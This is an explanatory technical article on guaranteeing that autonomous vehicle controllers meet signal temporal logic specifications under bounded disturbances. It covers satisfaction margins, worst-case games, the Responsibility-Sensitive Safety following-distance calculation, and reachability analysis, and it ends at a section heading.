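# Guaranteeing that autonomous controllers meet temporal specifications under bounded disturbances

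## What does it mean to satisfy a specification under every disturbance?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a car with adaptive cruise control, it reads the distance to the vehicle ahead and sets the throttle and brakes. Its designers can't fully predict the car's behaviour, because the road, the weather and other drivers also affect it. In one branch of control engineering, designers assume that these outside influences stay within stated limits and prove, before the machine runs, that the machine will meet its requirements however the influences vary within those limits.

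The approach borrows from formal methods, the mathematical techniques computer scientists use to check hardware and software. One widely used technique, model checking, explores every state a system can reach and returns a counterexample if any behaviour breaks the requirement. Wolff (2014) argued in *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* that autonomous vehicles need the same rigour, since their errors can cost lives. Wolff also explained that progress has been slower than in software because a vehicle moves continuously and its physics interacts with the logic of its task, which makes the mathematics much harder.

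### The system and its disturbances

The usual model of the machine is a differential equation:

x' = f(x, u, d)

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one instant, and x' is its rate of change. The controller chooses the control u, and the disturbance d is any input it does not choose. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives wind gusts, ocean currents, turbulence and slippery surfaces as examples of disturbances. The term also covers sensor errors, errors in the model f, and the actions of other agents.

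Take one car following another in a single lane. The state has three entries: the gap g between the cars, the follower's speed v, and the lead car's speed v_L. In the simplest version,

g' = v_L − v,  v' = u,  v_L' = d

The gap grows or shrinks with the difference in speeds. The controller sets the follower's acceleration u, and the driver in front sets the disturbance d. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control with Road Grade Preview and V2V Communication* (Firoozi, Nazari and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller model that uses forces instead of accelerations and includes air drag, rolling resistance and the slope of the road. The disturbance in that model is the lead car's total force.

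No guarantee can cover everything the lead car might do, so the model assumes that the disturbance d always stays within a set D. *An Adaptive-Sampling Control Framework for Constrained Linear Systems with Robust Safety Guarantees* (Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli, 2026) simulates car following with both cars' accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s² and their speeds between 0 and 40 m/s, so D is roughly the interval [−4, 4]. A lead car that could brake at 4 m/s² indefinitely would stop and then reverse into the follower at ever higher speed. The limits therefore depend on the lead car's speed. At 0.2 m/s, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, the hardest braking allowed is 2 m/s², just enough to stop the car in one step; at standstill it is zero. Without a restriction of this kind, the paper's computation of safe states returns an empty set.

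So D is a modelling decision. Tumova and colleagues point out that an overcautious estimate can leave no feasible plan, while an estimate that is too small can end in catastrophic failure. Any function of time with values in D counts as a possible disturbance signal, with no further assumptions about d. For example, the lead driver may brake gently, brake fully, or alternate between full brake and full throttle.

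The follower uses a feedback controller u = K(t, x), which maps the time and current state to a command. Substituting this controller into the model gives the closed-loop system x' = f(x, K(t, x), d). The starting state and the disturbance signal together determine exactly one trajectory.

Satisfying a specification under every disturbance can require feedback. In the simulation by Schutz and colleagues, the lead car starts at 25 metres per second, 70 metres ahead, and the follower must keep the gap between 5 and 100 metres. Suppose the follower had to commit in advance to a fixed schedule of accelerations. Ten seconds later, the lead car might have stopped after about 78 metres, or sped up to 40 metres per second and covered about 372. These positions are almost 300 metres apart, but the permitted window is only 95 metres wide, so no schedule suits both. A feedback controller can adjust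 because it measures the gap as it changes.

### Writing the requirement down

The requirement "drive safely" is too vague for anyone to prove that a controller meets it. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating precisely how a system must behave over time.

The basic temporal logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time: "next", "until", "always" (written G, for globally) and "eventually" (written F, for future). The formula is true or false of a whole sequence of steps. Wolff lists four patterns that cover much of what vehicles have to do: safety (always avoid B), response (if A, then B), persistence (eventually stay in A for good) and recurrence (visit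 A repeatedly). Recurrence is GF A and persistence is FG A, so reversing the order of the operators changes "keep coming back to the charger" into "eventually stay at the charger for good".

It is easy to write a formula that doesn't express the intended requirement. In their tutorial, Tumova and colleagues express the requirement that a robot avoid an epoxy floor as ¬G epoxy. Under their own definitions, that formula excludes only a robot that is on the epoxy the whole time. The formula for staying off it is G ¬epoxy. A controller could provably satisfy the first formula and still drive across the floor, because the proof covers only the formula as written.

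LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them, and its basic statements are simply true or false, with no reference to numerical quantities. Specifications for vehicles need both distances in metres and times in seconds. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) filled this gap by introducing a logic for continuous signals, now called signal temporal logic (STL). Its early applications were in electronics. A typical requirement, from *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Maler and Ničković), is that a signal always stay below 6 in absolute value and that, within 600 time units of a trigger, it drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300.

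The building block of an STL formula is an inequality on the state, such as g − 5 ≥ 0. Each temporal operator then carries an interval [a, b], counted from the moment t at which one evaluates the formula:

| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| G[a,b] p | p holds at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] p | p holds at some moment from t + a to t + b |
| p U[a,b] q | q holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and p holds from t until then |

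A trajectory satisfies the formula φ when φ is true of it at time 0. Satisfaction is binary, but the satisfaction margin also measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates φ.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether p must hold at the starting moment t. Maler and Ničković do not require this, while Tumova and colleagues do. The two versions agree for a vehicle that moves continuously, in a corridor that includes its boundary, because a vehicle that is inside at every moment just after the start was also inside at the start. They can differ for signals that jump, such as the position of a switch.

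Three requirements show the operators at work.

- G (g > 0). The gap is positive at every moment, so the follower never hits the lead car. Schutz and colleagues ask for more, which in this notation is G (5 ≤ g ≤ 100).
- F[7,8] (x ∈ A). At some moment between 7 and 8 seconds, the vehicle is in zone A. Touching the zone for an instant is enough, and the formula does not restrict where the vehicle goes before or afterwards.
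- (x ∈ C) U[0,60] (x ∈ Dock). The vehicle stays in corridor C until it docks, and it docks within 60 seconds. A vehicle that hovers in the corridor forever fails, however safe it is. After docking, the formula demands nothing more.

The second formula is easy to confuse with G[7,8] (x ∈ A), which requires the vehicle to stay in the zone from 7 to 8 seconds. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova, 2024) sets this stricter task for an underwater vehicle.

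STL's added expressiveness makes verification and synthesis harder. Both are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that an algorithm exists which always finishes with the right answer, but according to Tumova and colleagues they are generally undecidable for STL. Researchers therefore often work with a restricted part of STL. Verhagen and colleagues, for instance, allow no temporal operator inside another, so their method does not cover the circuit requirement above, where "stay there for 300" sits inside "within 600".

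### The guarantee

The pieces now combine into one statement. Let X0 be the set of states in which the system may start. A controller K achieves robust satisfaction of φ when:

for every x0 ∈ X0 and every disturbance signal d with values in D, the trajectory of x' = f(x, K(t, x), d) from x0 satisfies φ

Verhagen and colleagues define a "disturbance robust" controller in essentially this way. The definition includes the set X0 because a follower that starts one metre behind a slower car at motorway speed will crash under any controller.

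*Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest picture in its version for systems that move in discrete steps. A specification is a set of permitted state sequences, and the controller succeeds when every sequence that a disturbance in D can produce is in that set. A single sequence outside the set refutes the guarantee. In the continuous case there are infinitely many disturbance signals, so test drives cannot establish the guarantee by checking them all.

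The order of the words also matters. The controller comes before the disturbances, so one K must work for all of them. The reverse, "for every disturbance there is a control that works", is far weaker because it lets the commands depend on braking that has not happened yet.

Robust satisfaction of an "eventually" requirement means that every possible trajectory meets it, though not necessarily at the same time. Suppose a drone must pass through a zone between 7 and 8 seconds. With a tailwind it enters at 7.1 seconds and leaves at 7.4; with a headwind it enters at 7.6 and leaves at 7.9. Both trajectories satisfy F[7,8] (x ∈ A), yet there is no single moment at which the drone is sure to be in the zone. For an "always" requirement, it is enough to check every state the system could be in at each moment.

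Much ordinary engineering offers a weaker guarantee. The simplest check is to set d to zero and examine the resulting trajectory. In the car-following case, the lead car then never changes speed, so a follower passes this check even if it approaches fast and slows only at the last moment. Many cruise controllers keep a gap equal to a fixed standstill distance plus the distance the car travels in a set number of seconds at its own speed. Firoozi and colleagues note that such spacing rules do not in general guarantee safety. They call a cruise controller safe only if the follower can avoid a collision whatever the front vehicle does.

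A trajectory that meets its specification by a wider margin without disturbances does not necessarily withstand larger ones. Verhagen and colleagues compare two routes for their underwater vehicle, which has to pass a rock on its way to the zone. Both routes succeed in still water. The first takes the vehicle deeper into the zone and gets it there earlier, so it scores higher on the usual measures of how well a trajectory meets its specification. The second withstands a stronger current because the vehicle exposes less of its surface to the water pushing it towards the rock.

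The other alternative is to guarantee that the trajectory satisfies φ with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This requires a probability distribution for the disturbance, whereas robust satisfaction requires only bounds. If d is certain to stay in D, robust satisfaction implies success with probability 1, whatever the distribution. The reverse does not hold, since a controller can meet a 99.9% target and still fail every time the lead car brakes in one particular way. But many standard noise models, including the Gaussian, are unbounded, so no bounded D is certain to contain the disturbance. Robust satisfaction then guarantees only that φ holds with at least the probability that the disturbance stays in D for the whole run.

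A probabilistic guarantee makes more sense when the designer can measure how a disturbance is distributed, as is often possible with sensor noise. The intentions of the driver in front mostly have no measurable distribution, so a worst-case guarantee suits them better, because a limit on how hard a car can brake is easier to defend than a probability that it will brake.

### What assurance adds

Assurance is broader than proof. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes it as providing justified confidence that a system has the properties it needs, through activities such as testing, verification and compliance with standards. An assurance case documents the grounds for this confidence as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that this argument is usually a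 hierarchy, in which a top claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on concrete evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists formal, statistical, empirical and operational evidence, and calls for the argument to show which assumptions these types of evidence share.

A proof of robust satisfaction is one piece of formal evidence in such a case. It shows that φ follows from the model f, the starting set X0 and the disturbance set D, but not that any of these match the real car. On ice, the follower's brakes may deliver much less than the 4 metres per second squared in the model. A lead car that hits a stationary lorry slows down far faster than its brakes could manage, which puts d outside D. The specification G (g > 0) places no requirement on the safety of a cyclist in the next lane. The proof supports a claim about the real car only as far as measurements, tests or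 operating restrictions support each of these assumptions.

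## How does treating the disturbance as an opponent turn safety into a margin?

Robust satisfaction is a claim about infinitely many trajectories, and a result of "true" for one of them doesn't help engineers find the dangerous ones. If a simulated drive ends without a crash, the result is "true" whether the cars came within a centimetre of each other or stayed a hundred metres apart. Engineers therefore replace true and false with a number, the satisfaction margin, and look for the disturbance that makes it smallest.

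### Scoring one trajectory

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) start with two signals that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever they drop below −10. Both meet this requirement, but one only just does, and a little bounded noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas measure this difference by how far each signal is from the nearest one with the opposite truth value, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment.

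In general, nobody can compute that distance directly, because the set of all signals that satisfy a formula has no convenient description. So Fainekos and Pappas also give a rule that works through the formula piece by piece. They use metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler adapted the idea to STL in 2010. Tumova and colleagues state the rule as follows, where ρ(φ, t) is the margin of the formula φ at time t on a given trajectory.

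| Formula | Satisfaction margin at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | the value μ(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t') for t' from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t') for t' from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t' from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t') and the lowest value of ρ(φ, ·) from t to t'; the margin is the largest of these results |

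The margin of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' margins, because every part must hold. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, so it takes the minimum over time. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because they need only one part or one moment to succeed.

Suppose a follower closes in on the car ahead and then drops back, and a sensor records the gap once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
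|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap g (m) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Margin of g ≥ 5 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Margin of g ≥ 10 | 10 | 4 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 3 |

The formula G[0,5] (g ≥ 5) has margin 2, the lowest number in its row, at 3 seconds. F[2,5] (g ≥ 10) has margin 3, because the gap recovers to 13 metres at the end. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives a margin of 2. G[0,5] (g ≥ 10) has margin −3, so the follower breaks that requirement by 3 metres.

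The until formula (g ≥ 5) U[2,5] (g ≥ 10) requires the gap to stay at 5 metres or more until it reaches 10 metres, at some time between 2 and 5 seconds. At 2, 3 and 4 seconds the gap is 1, 3 and 2 metres short of 10, so those moments contribute −1, −3 and −2. At 5 seconds the gap exceeds 10 metres by 3, but its lowest earlier value exceeds 5 metres by only 2, so that moment contributes 2. The margin is the largest of the four contributions, which is 2.

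A positive margin means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Fainekos and Pappas also prove the stronger result that if the margin is 2 metres, every trajectory that stays less than 2 metres from this one at every moment satisfies the formula too.

Reading the margin in metres depends on how the engineer writes the inequality. The requirement 100(g − 5) ≥ 0 holds exactly when g ≥ 5 does, but its margin is a hundred times larger. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) prove in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* that the margin can change by at most a constant times the largest change in the signal, provided each inequality has such a constant. Rescaling by 100 also multiplies the constant by 100, so a margin of 200 still corresponds to 2 metres. Scale also matters when a formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres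 per second, because the minimum compares the numbers without their units.

The table also covers only six instants. If the gap can change at up to 8 metres per second, it can change by 4 metres in the half second before or after a sample, which is more than the margin of 2. So these samples don't prove that the gap stayed above 5 metres between them. Samples every 0.4 seconds with the same margin would prove it, because the gap could then differ by at most 1.6 metres from its value at the nearest sample. Fainekos and Pappas generalize this idea into conditions under which a sampled check proves a continuous-time requirement.

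When the margin is exactly zero, the requirement may be true or false. The requirements g > 0 and g ≥ 0 have the same margin at every gap, but when the bumpers touch (g = 0), the first is false and the second is true. The margin can be zero even when the requirement is impossible to violate. Fainekos and Pappas consider "always, x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", which every signal satisfies. On the signal that stays at 0, both halves have margin zero, so the whole formula does too.

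As in that example, the rule can understate how much error a signal tolerates. Suppose the requirement is "always, x is between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1". Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so a signal at 0 tolerates errors of nearly 2, but the rule scores each range separately and returns 1. The mistake is on the safe side, and it disappears for satisfied requirements built only from "and" and "always", such as keeping clear of the car ahead.

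The satisfaction margin measures tolerance to errors in the signal's value, not in its timing. Donzé and Maler proposed time robustness for timing errors, and *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) restates it for discrete-time signals. The time robustness of a single inequality is the number of further steps for which its truth value lasts, positive if the inequality is true and negative if it is false. The same minimum and maximum rules then combine these values. If an inequality is true at steps 3, 4 and 5 and false at step 6, its time robustness at step 3 is 2, so a vehicle running up to two steps ahead of plan would still satisfy it. Counting backwards gives the tolerance for delays. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes shifting everything together from shifting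 each part by its own amount, as when several robots run late by different amounts. The tolerance for separate shifts is never larger than the tolerance for a common shift.

A system that tolerates a certain position error or a certain delay may fail when both occur. A vehicle that travels at 1 metre per second and must be past the 10-metre mark after 12 seconds tolerates a position error of 2 metres or a delay of 2 seconds. With both, it is only at 8 metres by then and fails. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) therefore replaces the two separate margins with a curve of the combinations a signal can withstand, such as 1 metre and 1 second in this example.

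### From one trajectory to all of them

For a fixed controller K, each starting state and disturbance signal produce one trajectory, and each trajectory has one margin. The worst-case margin is the smallest of them:

ρ*(K) = min over x0 in X0 and over signals d with values in D of ρ(φ, 0)

If the margins approach a lowest value without reaching it, ρ* is that limit. When ρ*(K) is positive, every trajectory has a positive margin and therefore satisfies φ, so the controller achieves robust satisfaction. When it is negative, at least one disturbance signal makes the system violate φ, and an engineer can replay that signal as a counterexample. When it is zero, we can't tell from ρ*(K) alone whether every trajectory satisfies φ, for the reasons above.

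Safety over infinitely many trajectories now depends on one number, the worst-case margin ρ*(K), so verification becomes a minimisation problem. The problem is still hard because it involves searching over disturbances, each of which is a whole function of time. Proving the controller safe also takes different evidence from proving it unsafe. Simulating many disturbances gives only an upper bound on ρ*(K), which is the lowest margin found so far. A proof of safety needs a lower bound that holds for every allowed disturbance, including those never simulated.

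Fainekos and Pappas point out that if bounded disturbances can never push the system further than δ from its undisturbed trajectory, and that trajectory satisfies the formula with a margin ε larger than δ, then every disturbed trajectory satisfies it too. For example, in the system x' = −x + d, with d between −0.5 and 0.5, the −x term pulls the state back towards zero and limits how far disturbances can push it. After t seconds, the distance from the undisturbed trajectory is at most 0.5(1 − e^(−t)), which is always less than 0.5. If a single simulation without disturbances shows a margin of 0.8, it is therefore enough to show that every disturbed trajectory satisfies the formula. Das and colleagues derive such limits for linear systems with many states.

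The test can reject a safe system because it requires every signal within δ of the undisturbed one to meet the specification, including signals that jump in ways no disturbance could produce.

When the engineer is also free to choose the controller, the problem becomes a max-min:

find the K that makes min over d of ρ(φ, 0) as large as possible

Treating the disturbance as an opponent creates a zero-sum game, in which one player tries to raise a score and the other tries to lower it. Verhagen and colleagues set up their synthesis problem with a "controller player" and a "disturbance player". They also use an old distinction from game theory between a game of kind, which a player wins or loses, and a game of degree, which has a numerical score. They convert the first into the second by assigning each state a number that is positive inside the target region and negative outside it. The controller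 wins the original game from any state where it can guarantee a positive score. Solving the game of degree, usually through a Hamilton-Jacobi equation when time is continuous, identifies those states.

Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to study pursuit and evasion. Hans Witsenhausen in the late 1960s, and Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes in the early 1970s, applied the same idea to control problems where the engineer knows only a set that contains the disturbance. Temporal logic later widened the range of requirements that could define the game's score.

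### Who moves first

A drone has to hover within 0.5 metres of a mark. Wind pushes it sideways at up to 1 metre per second in either direction, and its motors can move it at up to 1 metre per second. It starts on the mark, and the controller chooses one command for the next second. If the motors move the drone u metres and the wind moves it d metres, it ends up at u + d, and its margin is 0.5 − |u + d|.

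If the controller must choose its command before the wind acts, its best choice is u = 0. Wind at full strength then carries the drone 1 metre from the mark, for a margin of −0.5. If the controller knew the wind in advance, it would choose u = −d and stay on the mark, for a margin of +0.5. The drone is provably safe only in the second case, even though the drone, the wind limits and the requirement are the same in both.

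Moving second is never a disadvantage in such a game, so an engineer who lets the controller move second without justification gets a margin that is too high. The order of moves depends on the machine's hardware, specifically what it can measure, how quickly it can do so, and how soon its commands take effect.

Faster feedback narrows the difference. If the controller measures the drone's position every tenth of a second and cancels the error it finds each time, wind can move the drone at most 0.1 metres between corrections, and the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.4.

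Continuous time has no discrete steps, so the rules must specify what each player knows at every instant. Verhagen and colleagues let the disturbance respond at each moment to the command the controller has just chosen. But its strategy must be non-anticipative, meaning that its value at time t may depend on commands up to t but not on later ones. If two command signals agree for the first five seconds, the disturbance's responses to them must also agree for those five seconds. Without this rule, the disturbance could exploit commands the controller hadn't yet chosen, and the controller would lose the benefit of feedback.

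For many vehicle models, the result is the same whether the controller or the disturbance chooses first. If the command and the disturbance contribute separate terms to x', as they do for the drone, the best command at a given instant doesn't depend on the disturbance at that instant. The order still matters when the two interact inside f, or when the controller acts only at intervals.

The margin also depends on how accurately the controller knows the state. The form u = K(t, x) assumes that the controller sees x exactly. If the drone's position sensor is wrong by up to 0.3 metres, corrections every tenth of a second can guarantee only that the drone stays within 0.4 metres of the mark, and the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.1 metres. Witsenhausen, and Bertsekas and Rhodes, handled this case by having the controller track every state consistent with its measurements so far and choose a command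 that works for all of them.

Once the engineer fixes a deterministic controller, though, its response to every disturbance signal is determined, so some signal chosen in advance could achieve anything an adaptive opponent could. The minimum over all signals therefore already accounts for adaptive opponents.

### The worst case when following a car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applies worst-case reasoning to traffic in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

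Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a game that the controller cannot win, in which a car in the middle lane of a busy road has other cars on all sides. If the disturbance set lets the other drivers do anything they are physically able to do, they can crash into the middle car whatever it does, so no controller has a positive worst-case margin. The researchers therefore give up on guaranteeing that a car will never be in an accident, and aim to guarantee that it never causes one and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

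The simplest rule in the model covers following a car in the same lane. The lead car may brake at any rate up to B. After a reaction time T, the follower brakes at a rate of at least b. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, explains that the follower may do anything during the reaction time, and that the worst case is acceleration at its maximum rate a. The calculation treats the follower's own behaviour during that time as a disturbance too.

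To find the worst case, we only need to check the lead car braking at its limit from the start, rather than every possible braking pattern. Once the follower starts its emergency response, its path no longer depends on what the lead car does. The harder the lead car brakes at any moment, the slower it travels afterwards and the less far along the road it is at every later time. Braking at the limit from the start therefore gives the smallest gap at every moment.

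A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2b). Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with T = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 10 m/s².

| Contribution to the gap | Formula | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its speed while reacting | vT | 15.000 |
| Follower also accelerates while reacting | aT²/2 | 0.375 |
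| Follower then brakes to a stop from 31.5 m/s | (v + aT)²/(2b) | 99.225 |
| Lead car brakes to a stop from 30 m/s | −v_L²/(2B) | −45.000 |
| Gap needed | sum | 69.600 |

We subtract the lead car's stopping distance because the car moves that far forward before it stops. The follower needs 114.6 metres to stop and the lead car moves forward 45 metres, so the initial gap must be at least 69.6 metres.

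For the requirement G (g > 0), the worst-case margin of this emergency response is the current gap minus 69.6 metres. With a gap of 80 metres, the margin is 10.4 metres, so no permitted braking by the lead car can cause a collision. With a gap of 60 metres, the margin is −9.6 metres, and full braking by the lead car is the counterexample. The follower still needs 9.6 metres to stop when it reaches the stationary lead car, and hits it at about 9.8 m/s (35 km/h).

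The table also shows how much distance slow information adds. With T = 0, the follower would need 90 − 45 = 45 metres. The half-second delay adds 24.6 metres. The follower travels 15.375 of these while reacting, and needs the other 9.225 because it then has to brake from a higher speed.

The sum can be negative when the lead car is much faster than the follower, as it is when the follower drives at 10 m/s behind a car at 30 m/s. The formula then gives a required gap of zero, as described in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019).

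Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrects an error in the original derivation that Thusitha Parakrama had pointed out on LinkedIn. The original calculation used the follower's final speed of 31.5 m/s for the whole reaction time, although the follower only reaches that speed at the end. The error doubles the aT²/2 term, which adds 0.375 metres to the gap with the numbers above, so it was small and on the safe side.

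The formula is also limited because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough when the lead car can brake at least as hard as the follower, but otherwise the cars can collide while both are still moving. Suppose the lead car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², while the follower travels at 30 m/s, brakes at 10 m/s² and reacts instantly. Their stopping distances are 40 and 45 metres, so a gap of 6 metres looks sufficient. But after two seconds the lead car has covered 30 metres and the follower 40, so the follower has already hit it. The margin for "always" is the minimum over every moment of the drive, and here that minimum occurs while both cars are moving. Proofs that cover the whole motion are good protection against this oversight. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives one for the same-direction rule, using the differential equations for both cars.

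### Nature is not malicious

An obvious objection to treating the disturbance as an opponent is that wind doesn't adapt to the controller, and drivers rarely brake at the limit without a reason. The calculation above assumes that the lead car brakes as hard as it can just as the follower accelerates as hard as it can. Planning for that coincidence requires longer gaps, which reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If each car is 4.5 metres long and keeps a gap of 69.6 metres at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,460 cars an hour. With cars passing every 1.5 seconds, it would carry 2,400.

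The opponent is only a way of writing "for every disturbance", so the proof also holds if the disturbance is random. Part of the objection rests on the mistaken assumption that the wind must be acting against the drone deliberately.

Assuming the worst case in RSS also removes the need to estimate other road users' intentions, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes. The guarantee holds even if a driver brakes out of spite or to stage an insurance claim, as long as the braking stays within B.

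Perhaps the strongest reason to design for the worst case is that disturbances can be correlated. Suppose a drone has no way to correct its position, and each second a gust moves it 1 metre left or right. If the directions are independent coin tosses, the gusts mostly cancel. After 100 seconds the drone is typically 10 metres from its starting point, and it is more than 30 metres away in only about two flights in a thousand. But if the wind blows steadily from one side, every flight ends 100 metres away, which is the worst case. A designer who had assumed independence and allowed 30 metres would have too small a margin for all of these flights.

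The same example shows where the objection has force. When many small disturbances are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of their number, while the worst-case total grows with the number itself, so the worst case overstates the typical total more as the task gets longer. Feedback removes much of this problem, because a controller that corrects each gust as it comes doesn't let them add up. In car following there is little to average out, since one hard stop by the lead car is enough to cause a crash.

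Some of the lost performance comes from maximising the worst-case margin, when robust satisfaction only requires that margin to be positive. Suppose one controller has a worst-case margin of 1.1 metres and crawls, while another has 1.0 metres and drives normally. Maximising the worst case selects the first, though the second is just as certain to meet the specification. A designer can instead require a positive margin and choose among the controllers that have one by comfort, speed or fuel use. RSS similarly does not restrict the car's driving while the gap is larger than the safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid overly defensive driving because, in their view, it confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

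None of this recovers the 69.6 metres of road. That distance follows from the disturbance set, and the only way to reduce it is to justify a smaller set.

### What probabilities gain and lose

A probabilistic guarantee uses information that the worst-case approach ignores. A designer who knows that hard braking is rare can accept a smaller gap and state the resulting risk. The guarantee also gives a failure rate that people can compare with the accident rate of human drivers, which they cannot do with a margin of 10.4 metres.

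There are several ways to summarise a controller's margin across runs, and they can rank controllers differently. Suppose one controller always achieves a margin of 1 metre, and another achieves 10 metres in 99% of runs and −5 in the rest. The second has the better average, 9.85 metres, but fails in 1% of runs. The average is therefore a poor guide to safety, and researchers have developed measures that focus on bad outcomes. Tumova and colleagues mention a form of STL that limits the risk of violating each basic inequality. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) similarly defines the risk that a random signal has low time robustness.

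The part of a distribution that matters most for safety has the least data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers as about one per million hours and argue that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. If a system causes a fatal accident with a small probability p in each hour, it has about a 37% chance of completing a test of 1/p hours without one. So even a billion hours of testing, about 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, would often fail to distinguish a car that just misses the target from one that never causes a fatal accident. The test would also have to start again after every change to the planning software.

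Simulated driving has the same problem, in their view, because other drivers react to what the car does. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy well but fail to show that a new policy confuses people with an odd manoeuvre. The distribution of the disturbance depends on the controller, so data collected with the old controller may not describe the new one. A worst-case analysis avoids this as long as the disturbance limits hold for both controllers.

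This argument is strong against measuring a whole car's safety by counting miles, but weaker for sensor errors, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves treat by probability. They argue that with redundant sensing systems, data on the order of 100,000 hours of driving is enough to support the one-in-a-billion target. This depends on the systems failing independently. Two systems that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would then fail together in one hour out of ten billion. But thick fog or low sun can affect both at once, in which case their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

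## How is a given controller checked against every disturbance?

For most systems, engineers can't calculate a fixed controller's worst-case margin ρ* exactly, so they bound it from above and below. Simulations give the upper bound. For the lower bound, engineers compute a set that contains every state the system could reach and take the worst margin in that set. If zero lies between the two bounds, engineers must tighten at least one of them to determine whether the controller meets the specification under every disturbance.

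### Propagating a set

Suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane. In each time step the controller removes half of the error, and wind pushes the car up to 0.1 metres to either side:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + d(k),  |d(k)| ≤ 0.1

The car starts at the centre and must always stay within 0.3 metres of it, which in temporal logic is G (|x| ≤ 0.3).

Forward reachability analysis follows all possible trajectories at once by applying the equation to a set of states rather than a single state. Here the set starts as the point 0. Halving leaves it at 0, and adding every possible gust turns it into the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. In the second step, halving shrinks the interval to ±0.05 and the gusts widen it to ±0.15. The third step gives ±0.175. Each radius is half the previous one plus 0.1, so the radius after k steps is 0.2(1 − 0.5^k), which approaches 0.2 but never reaches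 it. The car therefore always stays more than 0.1 metres inside its limit, and ρ* is at least 0.1.

One simulation gives the upper bound on ρ*. If the wind blows at full strength from the same side for ten steps, the car ends up 0.1998 metres from the centre, with a margin of 0.1002. So ρ* lies between 0.1 and 0.1002, and a longer simulation would narrow the gap.

With more than one state variable, the sets need a shape that a computer can store and update efficiently. A common choice is the zonotope, which has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p called generators. It contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p with each α between −1 and 1. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn, such as a parallelogram. To apply a linear system's matrix to a zonotope, the computer multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. To add a disturbance set,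 it appends that set's generators to the list. After three steps, the lane example has the generators 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, which add up to the radius of 0.175.

A poorly chosen set shape can make the lower bound uselessly loose. For example, if a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step with no disturbance, the true reachable set never grows. But a program that stores sets as axis-aligned boxes must enclose the rotated square in a new box at each step, and each box is √2 times wider than the last. After eight steps, or one full turn, the computed set is 16 times too wide. Zonotopes avoid this error because they can be rotated exactly.

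In continuous time, some error is unavoidable because the exact reachable set can't be computed in general. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) divides time into short steps and computes one set for each end point and another for the interval between. For the interval, it encloses the sets at both ends in a single zonotope, then enlarges the zonotope to allow for the curvature of the trajectories and for disturbances that change within the step. Every approximation makes the set larger, so it contains every state the system can reach. It may also contain states the system can't reach, which reduces the lower bound.

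### Temporal logic on sets

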